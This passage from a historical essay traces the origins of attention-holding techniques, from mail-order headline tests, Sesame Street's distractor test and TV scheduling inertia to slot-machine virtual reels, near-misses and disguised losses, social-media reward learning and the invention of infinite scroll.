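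That is a curiosity headline in form, and the school could count the responses using the coupon underneath. People had therefore used the technique and measured its success some seventy years before news sites began testing headlines on their visitors.

Mail-order firms paid for every line of space and wanted buyers, so their tests favoured small type, plain pictures and long explanations. Hopkins warns that an entertaining advertisement attracts people who are looking for entertainment. Reply counts could also mislead because some replies came from people who would never buy, and careful advertisers therefore calculated the cost per customer. An app that is paid for minutes of attention has much less reason to turn away people who want entertainment or will never buy. The coupon record is strong evidence that advertisers were already searching for headlines that made people act, and weaker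 evidence that they were searching for headlines that kept people occupied.

Much of that record probably stayed private: Hopkins describes agencies as storehouses of results that remained with the firm when individuals left.

### The Sesame Street distractor

The Children's Television Workshop, which launched *Sesame Street* in 1969, did search for material that held attention from one moment to the next. The programme consisted of short segments, and a child at home could turn away from any of them. Horne (1973), in *Guidelines for Better Children's Television Programming*, a dissertation written from inside the Workshop, sets out its "distractor" test:

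1. A child sat three or four feet from a television that played a black-and-white tape of the programme.
2. To one side, at an angle of about 45 degrees, a second screen of similar size showed colour slides, with a new one every 7.5 seconds.
3. The researchers kept a continuous record of whether the child's eyes were on the television.
4. The next child saw the same tape, but the tray of eighty slides began at a different picture. No moment of the programme therefore had to compete with the same slide every time.
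5. The researchers combined the children's records into a graph with a score for each 7.5-second interval.

The producers could look at what had been on screen where the line dropped. The researchers also watched small groups of children and noted when they sang, pointed or talked over the programme. A former staff member told the Association for Psychological Science that they sometimes used eye-movement recorders too.

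Before *Sesame Street* first aired, the Workshop ran the test on more than thirty pieces of existing material. The children looked at the screen 91% of the time during *The Monkees*, a comedy about a pop group, 88% during a *Yogi Bear* cartoon and 44% during a film called *Two Knots*. Once *Sesame Street* was on air, the Workshop could use the same method to compare segments within one episode. In show 167, a rhythmic clapping game scored 93%, while a man introducing the letter V scored 58%.

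Three short animated films about the letter V each appeared twice in that episode. On the second showing, attention rose from 60% to 96% for one, from 76% to 91% for another and from 73% to 80% for the third. Their places in the running order could explain some of the rise, but a simple novelty effect would have produced a fall. Familiarity may itself hold small children's attention, so the presence of endlessly repeated videos in a children's feed is not enough to show that their appeal was first discovered through software.

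A researcher named Rust later looked for the features that successful segments shared. Five predicted high attention: action that moved the story along, strong rhythm with rhyme, children on screen, one character correcting another, and repeated attempts to reach a goal. Three predicted low attention, including a single person standing still and telling the audience something. Rust counted the high and low features in a segment and, if they balanced, looked at the segment before it. According to Horne, this rule predicted attention quite accurately for new children watching three other episodes. Rust's analysis also suggested that cartoons held children's attention because of their action, which live film could supply more cheaply. The first tests had suggested that children liked the animation itself.

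Horne says that producers had already guessed many of these features and that the analysis gave them more confidence. The staff had dropped or reworked other assumptions that failed in testing. As with Hopkins, people made the variants and used measurements to help choose between them. The process also gave writers general descriptions they could use for the next script, which a list of winning segments would not provide.

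The system was less automatic than popular accounts suggest. Horne reports that in show 167, most kinds of segment averaged between 77% and 84%, and the opening with its theme song got 62%. These figures don't fit Liukas's claim, in *How to get to Sesame Street*, that the Workshop released episodes only when they scored above 90% against the slides. Horne does mention 90%, but as the approximate share of production decisions that drew on research. Horne also warns that the Workshop had put little effort into validating its results, because it preferred to cover many practical questions quickly.

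*Sesame Street*'s producers wanted children's attention so that they could teach, and a child who watches a counting song to the end has not necessarily been exploited. But the method would work equally well for a producer who had no interest in teaching. Horne saw that the findings could also help make programmes less violent. If children watched violent programmes more for the action than for the killing, producers could offer them the action without the killing.

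Horne's account also gives unusually good evidence of inheritance. Many of the Workshop's writers and producers came from *Captain Kangaroo*, an older children's show, and brought its working documents with them. Its "theme sheet" became the Workshop's "assignment sheet". The original proposal for *Sesame Street* also called for teaching letters and numbers with catchy jingles modeled on television commercials. The staff histories and the proposal show that the Workshop copied these things, whereas similarity alone would have left open whether it arrived at them independently.

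### When the next programme simply starts

Broadcasting had a form of autoplay from the beginning, because one programme followed another unless the viewer changed the channel or switched off. Schedulers believed that a channel that attracted viewers early would keep them all evening. *The Television Audience* (Goodhardt, Ehrenberg and Collins, 1975) tested this belief using British viewing records.

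They first needed to know how much two audiences would overlap anyway, since people who like a channel watch it on many days. For programmes shown on the commercial channel ITV on different days, they found a simple rule:

expected share of programme A's audience that also watches B = 1.7 × B's share of all potential viewers.

In their sample of London housewives from April 1971, 30% watched ITV's *World in Action* at eight o'clock one Monday. The rule predicts that 51% of those who had watched ITV's seven o'clock programme would also see it. The actual figure was 65%, and the extra 14 percentage points came from the two programmes being adjacent. The excess was 4 points for the programme at nine and 1 point for the news at ten. A popular programme therefore increased the audience for the next one but had little effect on audiences later in the evening.

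Goodhardt and colleagues offered three explanations. Viewers might stay out of inertia, they might have tuned in early to wait for the later programme, or they might find that everything on the other channels was already half over. By 1975, ITV was deliberately creating the last situation by starting programmes at different times from the BBC, so that viewers would be less likely to switch. The BBC did the reverse with its own two channels, generally starting and ending programmes together to make switching easier.

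In *Micro-costs*, Esteves-Sorenson and Perretti (2012) separated inertia from the other explanations by using the fact that news on Italian channels followed different kinds of programme on different evenings. If viewers chose freely each time, a football match beforehand should not change the mix of men and women watching the news. According to Todesco's *The Remote Control Makes You Lazy and Channels Rich*, the data cover 1990 to 2003, when six channels had more than 90% of the audience. After football, men outnumbered women in the news audience, and after programmes aimed at women the reverse was true. The imbalance faded as the news went on and people gradually switched away.

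Across programmes, a 10% increase in demand for one raised the audience of the next by 2% to 4%. If a film drew 5.5 million viewers instead of 5 million, a following programme that would have had 4 million would typically gain another 80,000 to 160,000. Changing channel took only the press of a button, and experienced viewers with six channels had little to search through. Italian channels also rarely advertised the next programme during the current one, as ScienceBlog's *Television Viewers Procrastinate While Changing Channels* points out, so promotion can't explain the result. Esteves-Sorenson and Perretti concluded that viewers were procrastinating, putting off the switch because they could make it at any moment.

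The channels appear to have known how to use viewers' inertia. Their schedules were close to those that would make the most of it, and the study estimates that profits would have been 20% to 40% lower if the channels had ignored it. That estimate depends on a model of what viewers would have done under other schedules. The cause of the inertia is also open to some dispute. Schacham models viewers who have incomplete information about advertising breaks and learn as they watch, which also makes them stay with a channel and may be a sensible reason to do so.

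An unplanned schedule change in Spain supports the basic effect. In 2019 a legal ruling took the popular game show *Pasapalabra* off Telecinco, where it had run directly before the country's largest news broadcast. Richter estimates in *Lazily Informed* that the news lost about 28% of its audience as a result. The news had kept its time slot, so much of its apparent popularity must have come from the programme before it.

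Schedulers sometimes used the same inertia for purposes that viewers might endorse. A blog post, *Inertia in Television Viewing* (2012), quotes the Italian study on the BBC's practice of "hammocking", or placing a difficult programme between two entertaining ones. Rust had found a similar effect on a much smaller scale at the Workshop, where a dull segment held children better when it followed an appealing one.

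Starting the next programme unless the viewer prevents it is therefore old in form, and broadcasters had learned to profit from it well before streaming services adopted autoplay. But a broadcaster had to send everyone the same next programme, while a recommender can choose one for each viewer. Autoplay also removed a pause between programmes. The Italian channels had no such pause, but recorded video introduced one because viewers had to pick the next tape or click on the next clip.

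We can't use the historical figures to estimate the strength of autoplay. A 2% to 4% change in the evening news audience is a different measure from a change in how long one person watches clips on a phone, and a viewer with thousands of videos to choose from faces a different decision from one with six channels. Defaults still matter on newer sets, since Johnson et al. (2025), in *Default viewing*, found that people with internet-connected televisions often fall back on a habitual channel, guide or platform. But this doesn't establish that autoplay's designers took the idea from television schedules. They had all grown up with programmes that followed one another, and they could also have thought of the feature after noticing that people stopped watching when a video ended. Deciding between these explanations would take the kind of evidence Horne left for *Sesame Street*, such as a proposal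 that names its model or a document carried over from an earlier employer.

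## Slot machines: patents, regulators' rulings and laboratory tests

Documents of a kind missing for autoplay exist for slot machines. An inventor wrote down what a design was for, rival firms argued about it before regulators, and researchers later obtained the papers that set out the odds of particular games. We can therefore say who introduced some of the techniques and what they expected to gain. Laboratory tests of whether the techniques work have had mixed results.

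### Virtual reels

The reels of a mechanical slot machine determine the result of each play. Each reel is a wheel with pictures around its rim. A pin stops it at an unpredictable point, and the machine pays out if the right pictures line up. If there are R reels with N stops each, the rarest result comes up on average once in N^R plays. Three reels with 22 stops give 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations, so a casino that offered much more than 10,000 coins for a one-coin bet would lose money. Builders could lengthen the odds with more reels or bigger ones, but players could see the difference and tended to avoid those machines.

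Telnaes (1984) patented a way around this limit in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*. A computer inside the machine holds a list of numbers for each reel, now known as a virtual reel. The list has more numbers than the reel has stops, so some stops have several numbers and the others have one. When the player pulls the handle, the computer draws a number at random for each reel and brakes the reel at the matching stop. The physical reels only display a result that the computer has already chosen.

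In the patent's example, the physical reel has 22 stops and the virtual reel has 44. Cherries fill two of the 22 physical stops, so someone studying the reel would expect a cherry 9.1% of the time. But only three of the virtual reel's 44 numbers correspond to cherries, so the real chance is 6.8%. If all three reels had this layout, the odds of three cherries would lengthen from 1 in 1,331 to about 1 in 3,155 without any visible change to the reels.

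Few inventors of attention techniques have stated their intent as clearly as Telnaes did in the patent. Telnaes wrote that players' impressions of a machine might influence them more than published odds, so it was important to build one "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law. The patent also gives less troubling reasons, such as making the machine harder to tamper with and letting a factory use one standard reel for every model.

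The patent office accepted the design as new, but others had similar ideas at about the same time. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) reconstructs the events from transcripts of Nevada's regulatory hearings. In 1983, before the patent was granted, the casino company Elsinore asked the state's Gaming Control Board to approve machines with 88 virtual stops on each reel. It had already been running 44 of the machines at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas for almost three months. Elsinore's president, Bob Maxey, pointed out that video machines could already have any number of stops, since a reel drawn on a screen has no physical limits. Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, said people there had discussed the idea too. As with many of Merton's multiple discoveries, virtual reels would probably have appeared soon without the person who patented them.

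Some competitors objected at the hearing. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that a reel showing four sevens but playing as if it had one would visually mislead the player. In another message, he said Bally would sell such machines if the Board approved them and the market wanted them. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics described taking a visiting relative to the Four Queens and recommending the machine with the $2,500 jackpot, because he thought the casino had obviously made a mistake in offering so much. Foster had judged the odds by looking at the reels, even though he worked in the trade. The Board approved the machines unanimously.

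Maxey's main argument was that virtual reels made large jackpots possible. Harrigan later looked at two games used in Ontario with jackpot odds of 1 in 46,656 and 1 in 114,131. Their top prizes for a one-coin bet were only 800 and 1,000 credits, which an ordinary machine with 10,648 combinations could easily have offered. Large jackpots may explain why regulators accepted virtual reels, but not every later use of them.

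### Near-misses and the Nevada ruling

Slot machines produced near-misses, losing results that look close to a win, long before the machines contained computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, the industry had long conceded that three-reel machines carried more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third. A jackpot therefore often seemed to be forming until the last reel stopped. Skinner proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play again, and observed that a near-miss costs the machine's owner nothing.

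Virtual reels gave designers much finer control over near-misses. A slot machine's window usually shows the symbols just above and below the payline, the row that counts. If a designer assigns many numbers to the blank stops on either side of a jackpot symbol, the reel will often stop on one of those blanks, with the jackpot symbol visible next to it. The industry calls this clustering. Harrigan reproduces a reel with 22 physical and 64 virtual stops, on which the highest-paying symbol, the Double 7, appears twice. Each Double 7 has one number, and each blank beside it has four.

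| Where the Double 7 appears | If all 22 stops were equally likely | With the 64 virtual stops |
|---|---|---|
| On the payline | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 2 in 64 (3.1%) |
| Just above or below it | 4 in 22 (18.2%) | 16 in 64 (25%) |
| Near-misses for every hit | 2 | 8 |

Clustering makes the jackpot symbol land less often on the payline and more often just above or below it. Harrigan shows that this was a choice, though some officials in later hearings treated it as an unavoidable side effect of virtual reels. A designer could have kept the same jackpot odds without assigning extra virtual stops to the blanks beside the symbol.

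The 1983 transcript shows that manufacturers worked out early what the new mechanism could do, without needing an algorithm or much data. Pike told the Board that "phantom" jackpot symbols beside the payline would be false advertising. When asked whether IGT would make such machines, Pike said it would certainly want to if the Board allowed them, because they would be a competitive advantage.

The dispute decided in 1989 concerned a different method. Machines made by Universal, a Japanese company, first determined whether the player had won. After a loss, the software picked a losing combination from a table and displayed it, often with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. Pike, again representing IGT, acknowledged that its own machines had "subliminal inducements" above and below the line but said that IGT had not "toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, replied that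 this was like distinguishing between two and three months pregnant.

The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal and ordered it to alter its machines, which made up nearly 10% of the 122,000 slot machines in the state. Ed Allen, who led the regulator's technical staff, had argued that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting the symbols on the payline over many pulls. Universal's method made that impossible, but players could still estimate the odds this way on machines that used clustering. Nevada then banned any "variable secondary decision" that affects the result shown to the player, but its rules did not mention clustering. Ontario's draft standards of 2007 allowed jackpot symbols to appear beside the payline up to 12 times for each appearance on it, whereas Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly indicate a near-miss.

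The ruling therefore helped determine which kind of near-miss survived in Nevada. Designers had produced two, and the commission removed one because of how its software worked. The commission did not have to establish that either kind kept people playing, so its decision is poor evidence that near-misses are effective.

### Whether near-misses prolong play

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a simplified slot machine with two reels, each showing the same six pictures. The participant chose a picture on the left reel on some rounds, and the computer chose on the others. The right reel then spun, and the participant won 50 pence if it stopped on the chosen picture. If it stopped one place away, the round counted as a near-miss. Near-misses came up on a third of rounds, as often as they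 would on a fair reel, where each picture has two neighbours among the six.

Forty volunteers rated each result. They found near-misses less pleasant than clear misses, but said they were keener to continue after them when they had chosen the picture themselves. Most of this effect came from rounds where the picture stopped just past the payline. In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near-misses increased activity in some of the same regions as winning.

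Clark and colleagues suggest that near-misses exploit a kind of learning that works well elsewhere. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim has learned something useful and has reason to try again, but a near-miss on a slot machine carries no information about the next spin. This would explain why choosing the picture mattered, since choosing can make a game of chance feel like one of skill. However, the volunteers only rated how much they wanted to continue, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have played for longer.

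*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the studies that measured continued play and found serious problems in those most often cited as evidence that near-misses prolong it. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, people played a simulated machine on which near-misses came up 15%, 30% or 45% of the time. After the machine stopped paying out, the 30% group played about ten more times on average, compared with six or seven in the other groups. The number of plays varied so widely within each group that a few persistent people could have produced the difference.

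In another study, Côté and colleagues found that people played significantly longer when near-misses continued after the wins had stopped. However, in the first 48 plays, all nine wins had come directly after one of the 12 near-misses, so a near-miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play. Participants who continued after a near-miss were responding sensibly to a pattern that ordinary slot machines don't have.

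Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, beginning with eight pigeons. A bird pecked a white disc, and three circles lit up from left to right. Three red circles brought food. The team counted red on the first two circles as a near-miss and red on the last two as a "far miss", so both losing patterns contained the same amount of red. After training, the food stopped. In one phase near-misses replaced the wins, and in another far misses did. The birds averaged 613 pecks with near-misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version, where blue circles marked the losing positions, they averaged 678 with near-misses and 573 with far misses. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically reliable.

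The team adapted the game for students, who paid five cents a play and received 40 cents for a win. They could leave with their money at any time. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning, and again near-misses or far misses took their place. Among the 178 students who played that long, the type of miss did not reliably affect how long they continued.

In a third experiment, new pigeons learned that a coloured shape meant food, and they pecked eagerly at the shape itself. Once the food stopped, the birds pecked the disc no more when the shape appeared on 80% of trials than when it appeared on 20%. Since even a strong signal of food had no effect, the team concluded that counting responses after the rewards stop is an unreliable test. This weakens both the earlier studies that found an effect with this method and the team's own negative results. The students also came out ahead during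 the paying phase and never risked their own money, unlike most people in a casino.

Other evidence shows a similar gap between feelings and behaviour. In 10 of 11 studies covered by the systematic review *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, near-misses produced large skin responses, a sign of arousal. In a scratch-card replication by Stange and Dixon, listed in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, near-misses increased the urge to gamble but not the rate at which people bought more cards. Near-misses also did not lead to longer play or more bets among 36 people playing electronic roulette in a real casino, according to records cited by Pisklak and colleagues.

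Near-misses probably excite and frustrate people. The evidence that they prolong play is much weaker, although they might do so for people with gambling problems, whom few of these experiments tested. Manufacturers designed near-misses to hold players and kept using them for decades, but that doesn't establish that near-misses are attention exploits.

### Losses disguised as wins

Video screens let players bet on many lines at once, some running straight across the screen and others zigzagging through the rows of symbols. If a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and two of the lines pay four credits each, the player loses 12 credits overall. The machine still highlights the matching symbols, counts up the eight credits and plays a winning sound. A player who started with 200 credits and got this result 16 times in a row would hear a winning sound on every spin and have 8 credits left.

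Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues named these results in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010). They obtained the design documents for the game *Lucky Larry's Lobstermania* through a freedom of information request and analysed all 259,440,000 of its possible outcomes.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
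| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A player betting on one line hears winning sounds on about one spin in 20. Betting on all 15 lines raises that to about one in three, and more than half of those spins lose money. Gamblers typically spin every three to six seconds, or 600 to 1,200 times an hour. At the faster rate, a player betting on all 15 lines would hear a winning sound about every nine seconds.

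The team recruited 46 students who had not played casino slot machines in the past year and had them bet on all 15 lines of a real *Lobstermania* machine. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which increases when arousal makes people sweat. Among the 40 students with usable readings, real wins and disguised losses produced similar skin conductance responses, both larger than those to ordinary losses. The students' hearts, however, slowed more after real wins than after disguised or ordinary losses.

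The difference in skin response was modest, and the students were gambling with the researchers' money. Arousal also isn't the same as continued play, as the near-miss studies show. But later work supports the idea that the disguise matters. *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential* (Myles, Carter and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger reward-type brain response to disguised losses than to plain ones in 32 people. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), a negative sound replaced the positive one, and players' pauses before the next spin became more like those after an ordinary loss. The payout hadn't changed, so the machine's presentation must account for at least part of the response.

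Disguised losses could have arisen without anyone looking for them. If a game charges for every line and pays on each line separately, small payouts will often be less than the total bet. The original programmers may have programmed the machine to play the winning sound whenever it paid any credits. By the time Schüll interviewed designers, they were describing the effect openly. Dixon and colleagues quote Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming, who told Schüll that players have the perception of winning all the time when they really aren't. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." These remarks are good evidence that the designers knew what disguised losses did, but they don't show whether anyone had planned them.

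### Designers, players and the casino floor

Schüll's *Addiction by Design* draws on fifteen years of research in Las Vegas to explain how the whole machine developed. Schüll, an anthropologist, interviewed executives, engineers and marketers, as well as people who gambled for long stretches. Many of the heaviest players wanted to stay in what they called the "machine zone", a trance in which time, worries and other people faded away. They were not trying to win a fortune. The industry called what it wanted from them "time on device".

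Players discovered some of these exploits themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's detailed account of Schüll's book, some gamblers disliked even winning because it interrupted their rhythm. Others jammed something into the button so that the machine would keep playing without them. This gave them autoplay on machines that lacked it, and a manufacturer that noticed could add the feature without having invented it.

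Designers built most of the new variants, but they relied on what they knew of players' choices. Telnaes's patent starts from the observation that people avoided large machines. At the 1983 hearing, Maxey, an executive, described one group of customers who liked frequent small payouts and another who came to Nevada for a chance at a large jackpot. Virtual reels served the jackpot seekers, and multi-line video games later suited those who preferred frequent payouts. Maxey had described that preference years before Schüll began her fieldwork, even if nobody yet knew how long it could keep some players gambling.

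Casinos selected among the variants by deciding which machines to buy and keep. Player cards gave them better information by letting them follow each customer through a session. A coin counter, like the one in Telnaes's drawings, records how much a machine takes in, but not whether the coins came from one person or fifty. According to the reviewer, buttons and video screens also made games three to four times faster than levers and mechanical reels did. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* reports that Schüll found, in research by the gambling industry, that people who play faster also gamble for longer.

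This was a search with both variation and selection, and it used large amounts of behavioural data before machine learning was common. But it was less controlled than an A/B test because players choose their own machines. A popular game may earn more because it is near the entrance or because of the kind of person who likes it. Elsinore's trial at the Four Queens had the same weakness. Without a proper comparison, even specialists could credit the wrong feature, as Pike may have when he suggested that near-misses might explain the machines' success. The Board assured him that the machines didn't show jackpot symbols beside the payline more often than they should.

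Schüll's interviews are strong evidence of what the industry was aiming for, but weaker evidence of how much each group contributed. To work that out, a historian would need records of the games that failed on the casino floor as well as those that sold. The surviving documents suggest that people shaped the games at every stage. Inventors and designers proposed mechanisms, players showed what they would tolerate or wanted more of, and casinos kept whatever earned money. Disguised losses are the best candidate for a feature that emerged from this process before anyone understood it, because they follow from the arithmetic of multi-line betting.

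### Whether apps borrowed from casinos

Many writers describe social media as a slot machine in the pocket. In April 2026, Schüll told NPR that four features help hold people at video slots: playing alone, an endless supply, speed, and "teasing", or giving people almost what they want. She was surprised when the same features began to appear in phone and tablet apps around the early 2010s. Michigan Public's article on her comments traces the features to "surprising roots in the gambling industry".

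The order of events fits both borrowing and independent invention, since two industries with similar incentives and similar screens could well arrive at similar products. A phone is a personal screen, so people mostly use it alone whatever its designers have read. Faster networks speed up every app. A company paid for attention has a reason to avoid running out of material, just as a casino does. The evidence in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Social media copies gambling methods 'to create psychological cravings'* doesn't fully support its title. Schüll says that companies such as Facebook use methods "similar to" the gambling industry's, and the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris likens pull-to-refresh to a slot machine's lever. Both compare finished products, and neither identifies an employee, document or purchase that carried a method from a casino to an app.

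Borrowing is documented at the level of general ideas. *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* quotes Skinner's remark from the 1950s that the power of unpredictable reward schedules "has long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments". Gamblers and casino owners were already familiar with the practice when Skinner measured its effect in animals and stated the general principle. A later designer who cites Skinner on unpredictable rewards is therefore drawing on an idea used earlier in gambling, even if that designer has never studied a slot machine.

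Two writers brought these ideas into software design. B. J. Fogg, who ran a laboratory on persuasive technology at Stanford University, included conditioning among the tools for changing behaviour in his 2003 textbook *Persuasive Technology*. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a popular guide for product designers, made variable reward one of four steps in a cycle meant to form habits, and explained it with Skinner's experiments and slot machines. Anyone who built a feature by following *Hooked* was knowingly using a principle that casinos already used.

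*Hooked* can't have been the source of Facebook's Like button, which the company introduced in 2009, five years before the book appeared. Eyal was partly describing products that had already succeeded, much as Skinner had described casinos. Fogg's textbook came early enough to have influenced those products, but that doesn't prove that a particular team used it. The slot-machine slides presented inside Google show that people there knew the comparison, but they could help explain where a feature came from only if they predate it.

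The claim that apps tease their users also needs better evidence. In the NPR report, the psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow says that an app works out what people want and then withholds it, offering something close and then something closer. A recommender that predicts imperfectly could produce the same experience. If only the seventh of ten videos is what the viewer hoped for, the first six may be wrong predictions. To establish deliberate withholding, researchers would need ranking records showing that the system held back the item it predicted would please the viewer most.

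### What likes can tell us about reward schedules

People seem to learn from the rewards they get on social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. It treated posts as lever presses in a Skinner box and likes as the food.

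Their model concerns the time between posts. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing the likes that another post would have earned. When likes have been plentiful, waiting costs more, so the user should post sooner. In a simple version of this theory, the effort cost of leaving a gap of length t is C/t and the cost of waiting is R × t, where R is the average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest when

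t = √(C/R).

If the rate of reward rises fourfold, the best gap is half as long. In the team's full model, users also revise their estimate of R after each post, depending on whether it did better or worse than expected.

For about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Past likes helped predict the time until the next post on all four sites. Observational data can't rule out every other cause, since someone on an exciting holiday might post more often and also get more likes. The team therefore ran an online experiment with 176 people, varied the rate of likes, and confirmed that it affected how quickly people posted.

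*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) found that reward learning is only part of the explanation. It compared seven models using posts by 2,696 Twitter users, with an exploratory analysis of 1,138 people and a preregistered repeat on the other 1,558. In both groups, the best-fitting models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, so the most active users may respond less to new likes than the slot-machine comparison implies.

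Neither study shows that a platform designed a variable-ratio schedule. Lindström and colleagues point out that their central prediction is the same whether rewards depend on the number of actions or become available at particular times. A good fit to the model is evidence that people respond to the rate of likes, but it doesn't show who determined that rate or whether anyone made it unpredictable on purpose.

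Uneven content is enough to make rewards unpredictable. A wedding photograph will usually get more likes than a picture of lunch, and either will get fewer if the user's friends are asleep. Rewards are also unpredictable for someone who only reads. Suppose that one post in ten on a plain list, newest first, interests a particular reader. The reader will have to look at ten posts on average to find a good one, but any given search might take one post or thirty. This is in effect a variable-ratio reward, although nobody has set a schedule. People who browse market stalls or second-hand bookshops are rewarded in much the same way.

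A slot machine is different because its maker chooses the odds. The designer of the reel in Harrigan's example gave the Double 7 two numbers out of 64 and gave many more to the blanks beside it, and both decisions are visible in the layout. An engineer could schedule social rewards in a similar way, for instance by holding back likes and releasing them in irregular bursts. The code would then contain a rule for the delay, and an experiment could compare users who got their likes at once with users who got the same number later. Ranking the best posts first might make rewards more regular, unlike those of a slot machine, because readers would see fewer dull posts.

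## Who built infinite scroll, autoplay and other interface features

Three teams worked on infinite scroll or similar designs in the mid-2000s. A travel technology company published one in 2005, Microsoft was working on another at about the same time, and the designer Aza Raskin built a version in 2006. Raskin is usually described as the sole inventor, who came to regret his invention. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media, and when he testified against Meta in 2026, several reports introduced him as the feature's inventor. All three teams left dated records of what they had built and what they wanted it to do.

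### Three teams with the same complaint

*Death to Paging!* (2005), a post by the designer Bill Scott on the blog Looks Good Works Well, describes how the travel company Sabre developed LiveGrid, a table that fetched rows as the user dragged the scroll bar. One of Sabre's web applications listed flights in a table, and users had to select several before moving on. The developers had planned for fewer than 500 rows, then learned that there would be tens of thousands, too many for a web page to load at once. They worried that if they divided the table into pages, users would think they had lost their selections whenever the page changed. They first made the table fetch each new page in the background. Users loved the speed but still asked to scroll, so the team built LiveGrid. In a demonstration with about 1,000 films, the screen showed ten at a time and the browser stored perhaps 30.

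Scott published the post on 28 June 2005. Three days later Ruby on Rails (2005), the blog of a web programming project, described LiveGrid as "endless scrolling", which supports that date. Scott had written a similar table for desktop software in 1998, knew of others, and didn't claim to have invented the idea. He cited clients' repeated requests for it as evidence and listed familiarity and ease of use as its advantages.

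At Microsoft, the idea for infinite scroll came from records of what users did. Williams, in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, recalls reading through MSN Search user sessions with Nick Craswell and Julie Farago over lunch in 2005. Image search engines at the time showed roughly twenty pictures a page. People stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of ordinary web queries but only 43% of image queries, and it took eight pages of image results to cover 75%. One person had gone past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake. Williams considers it an obvious step from there to more pictures per page, and then to an endless page, although the team's version stopped at 1,000 images.

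Williams wrote this account in 2012, but documents from 2006 support it. That March, Kennedy (2006) reported in *Windows Live Search updates* that Microsoft had found about 60% of users asked for more than one page in services such as image search. That is close to the 57% of queries that Williams's figure implies. In February, Microsoft had applied for a patent, *Object search ui and dragging object results*, in which Farago, Williams and colleagues (2010) call repeated paging slow and tedious and offer infinite scrolling as the remedy.

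The patent is less useful for deciding who had the idea. It names nine inventors, including Farago and Williams but not Craswell. The grant also does not mean that examiners thought infinite scroll was new in itself, because each main claim combines it with other tools, such as a way of showing a picture on top of the web page it came from.

Microsoft released infinite scroll on its Live.com site in March 2006. BetaNews' *Microsoft Debuts Windows Live Search* describes infinite scrolling for images and a "smart scroll" for web results. Image searchers clicked through many pages, so Microsoft removed the need to click. Most web searchers never clicked "next page", so Microsoft removed the link, as Live.com explained in a statement quoted by Matt (2006) in *No more "more" pages?*, a post on the blog of the software firm 37signals. The team used data throughout, but nearly opposite findings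 led to the same feature, so people had to decide what the data meant and what to build.

Raskin's company, Humanized, presented its version in 2006 as part of a news reader. Matt credits the company's explanation to Raskin's colleague Atul Varma, who argued that clicking for the next page distracts people from what they are reading. He advised designers, "Don't force the user to ask for more content: just give it to them."

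On 19 July 2006 Raskin wrote under Matt's post that his team had learned of Live.com only after building their own reader. We have only his word for this, but he gave it publicly at the time, after other commenters had pointed out the resemblance. Infinite scroll therefore looks like one of Merton's multiple discoveries. But sincere inventors can be mistaken about where they got an idea. ignore the code's *New Design Patterns for the Web* proposed the same feature in 2009. Its writer, who used Google Reader every day, then learned that Google Reader already had the feature and conceded that the idea may have come from there.

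The three designs differed in how they showed the length of the list. Sabre's scroll bar represented the whole table, and Microsoft's patent describes one sized to the number of results, so users could judge how far through the list they were. Humanized's page kept getting longer as the reader approached the end, as social media feeds do today. By 1998, desktop programmers were already loading more material as users scrolled, so Raskin's team has a stronger claim to have been early if the technique is defined as a page whose end keeps receding. Under either definition, people designed it without an automated search.

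### What critics noticed in 2006

Designers started complaining on the day Live.com's new search appeared. King (2006), writing to a mailing list, called its scroll bars "baffling in their design". Miksovsky (2006) found the image search much faster to use than Google's separate pages, but so sluggish that it seemed unresponsive. A reader named Matt objected that Humanized had turned the scroll bar into "a liar", because the apparent bottom of the page was really the middle. Other readers pointed out that people couldn't bookmark their place or return to an item they had already seen.

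Microsoft had promised that the new search would help people "get their answer fast", according to CreativePro's *Microsoft Unveils Windows Live Search Beta*, but Live.com later reported as a success that people were looking at more results than before. In the comments under Matt's post, someone called pwb asked whether that was really the objective. Someone who finds the right answer at once looks at very few results. Another commenter, Bob, wrote within months of the feature's release that the pause at the bottom of a page can be good for people because it makes them think about what they are looking for.

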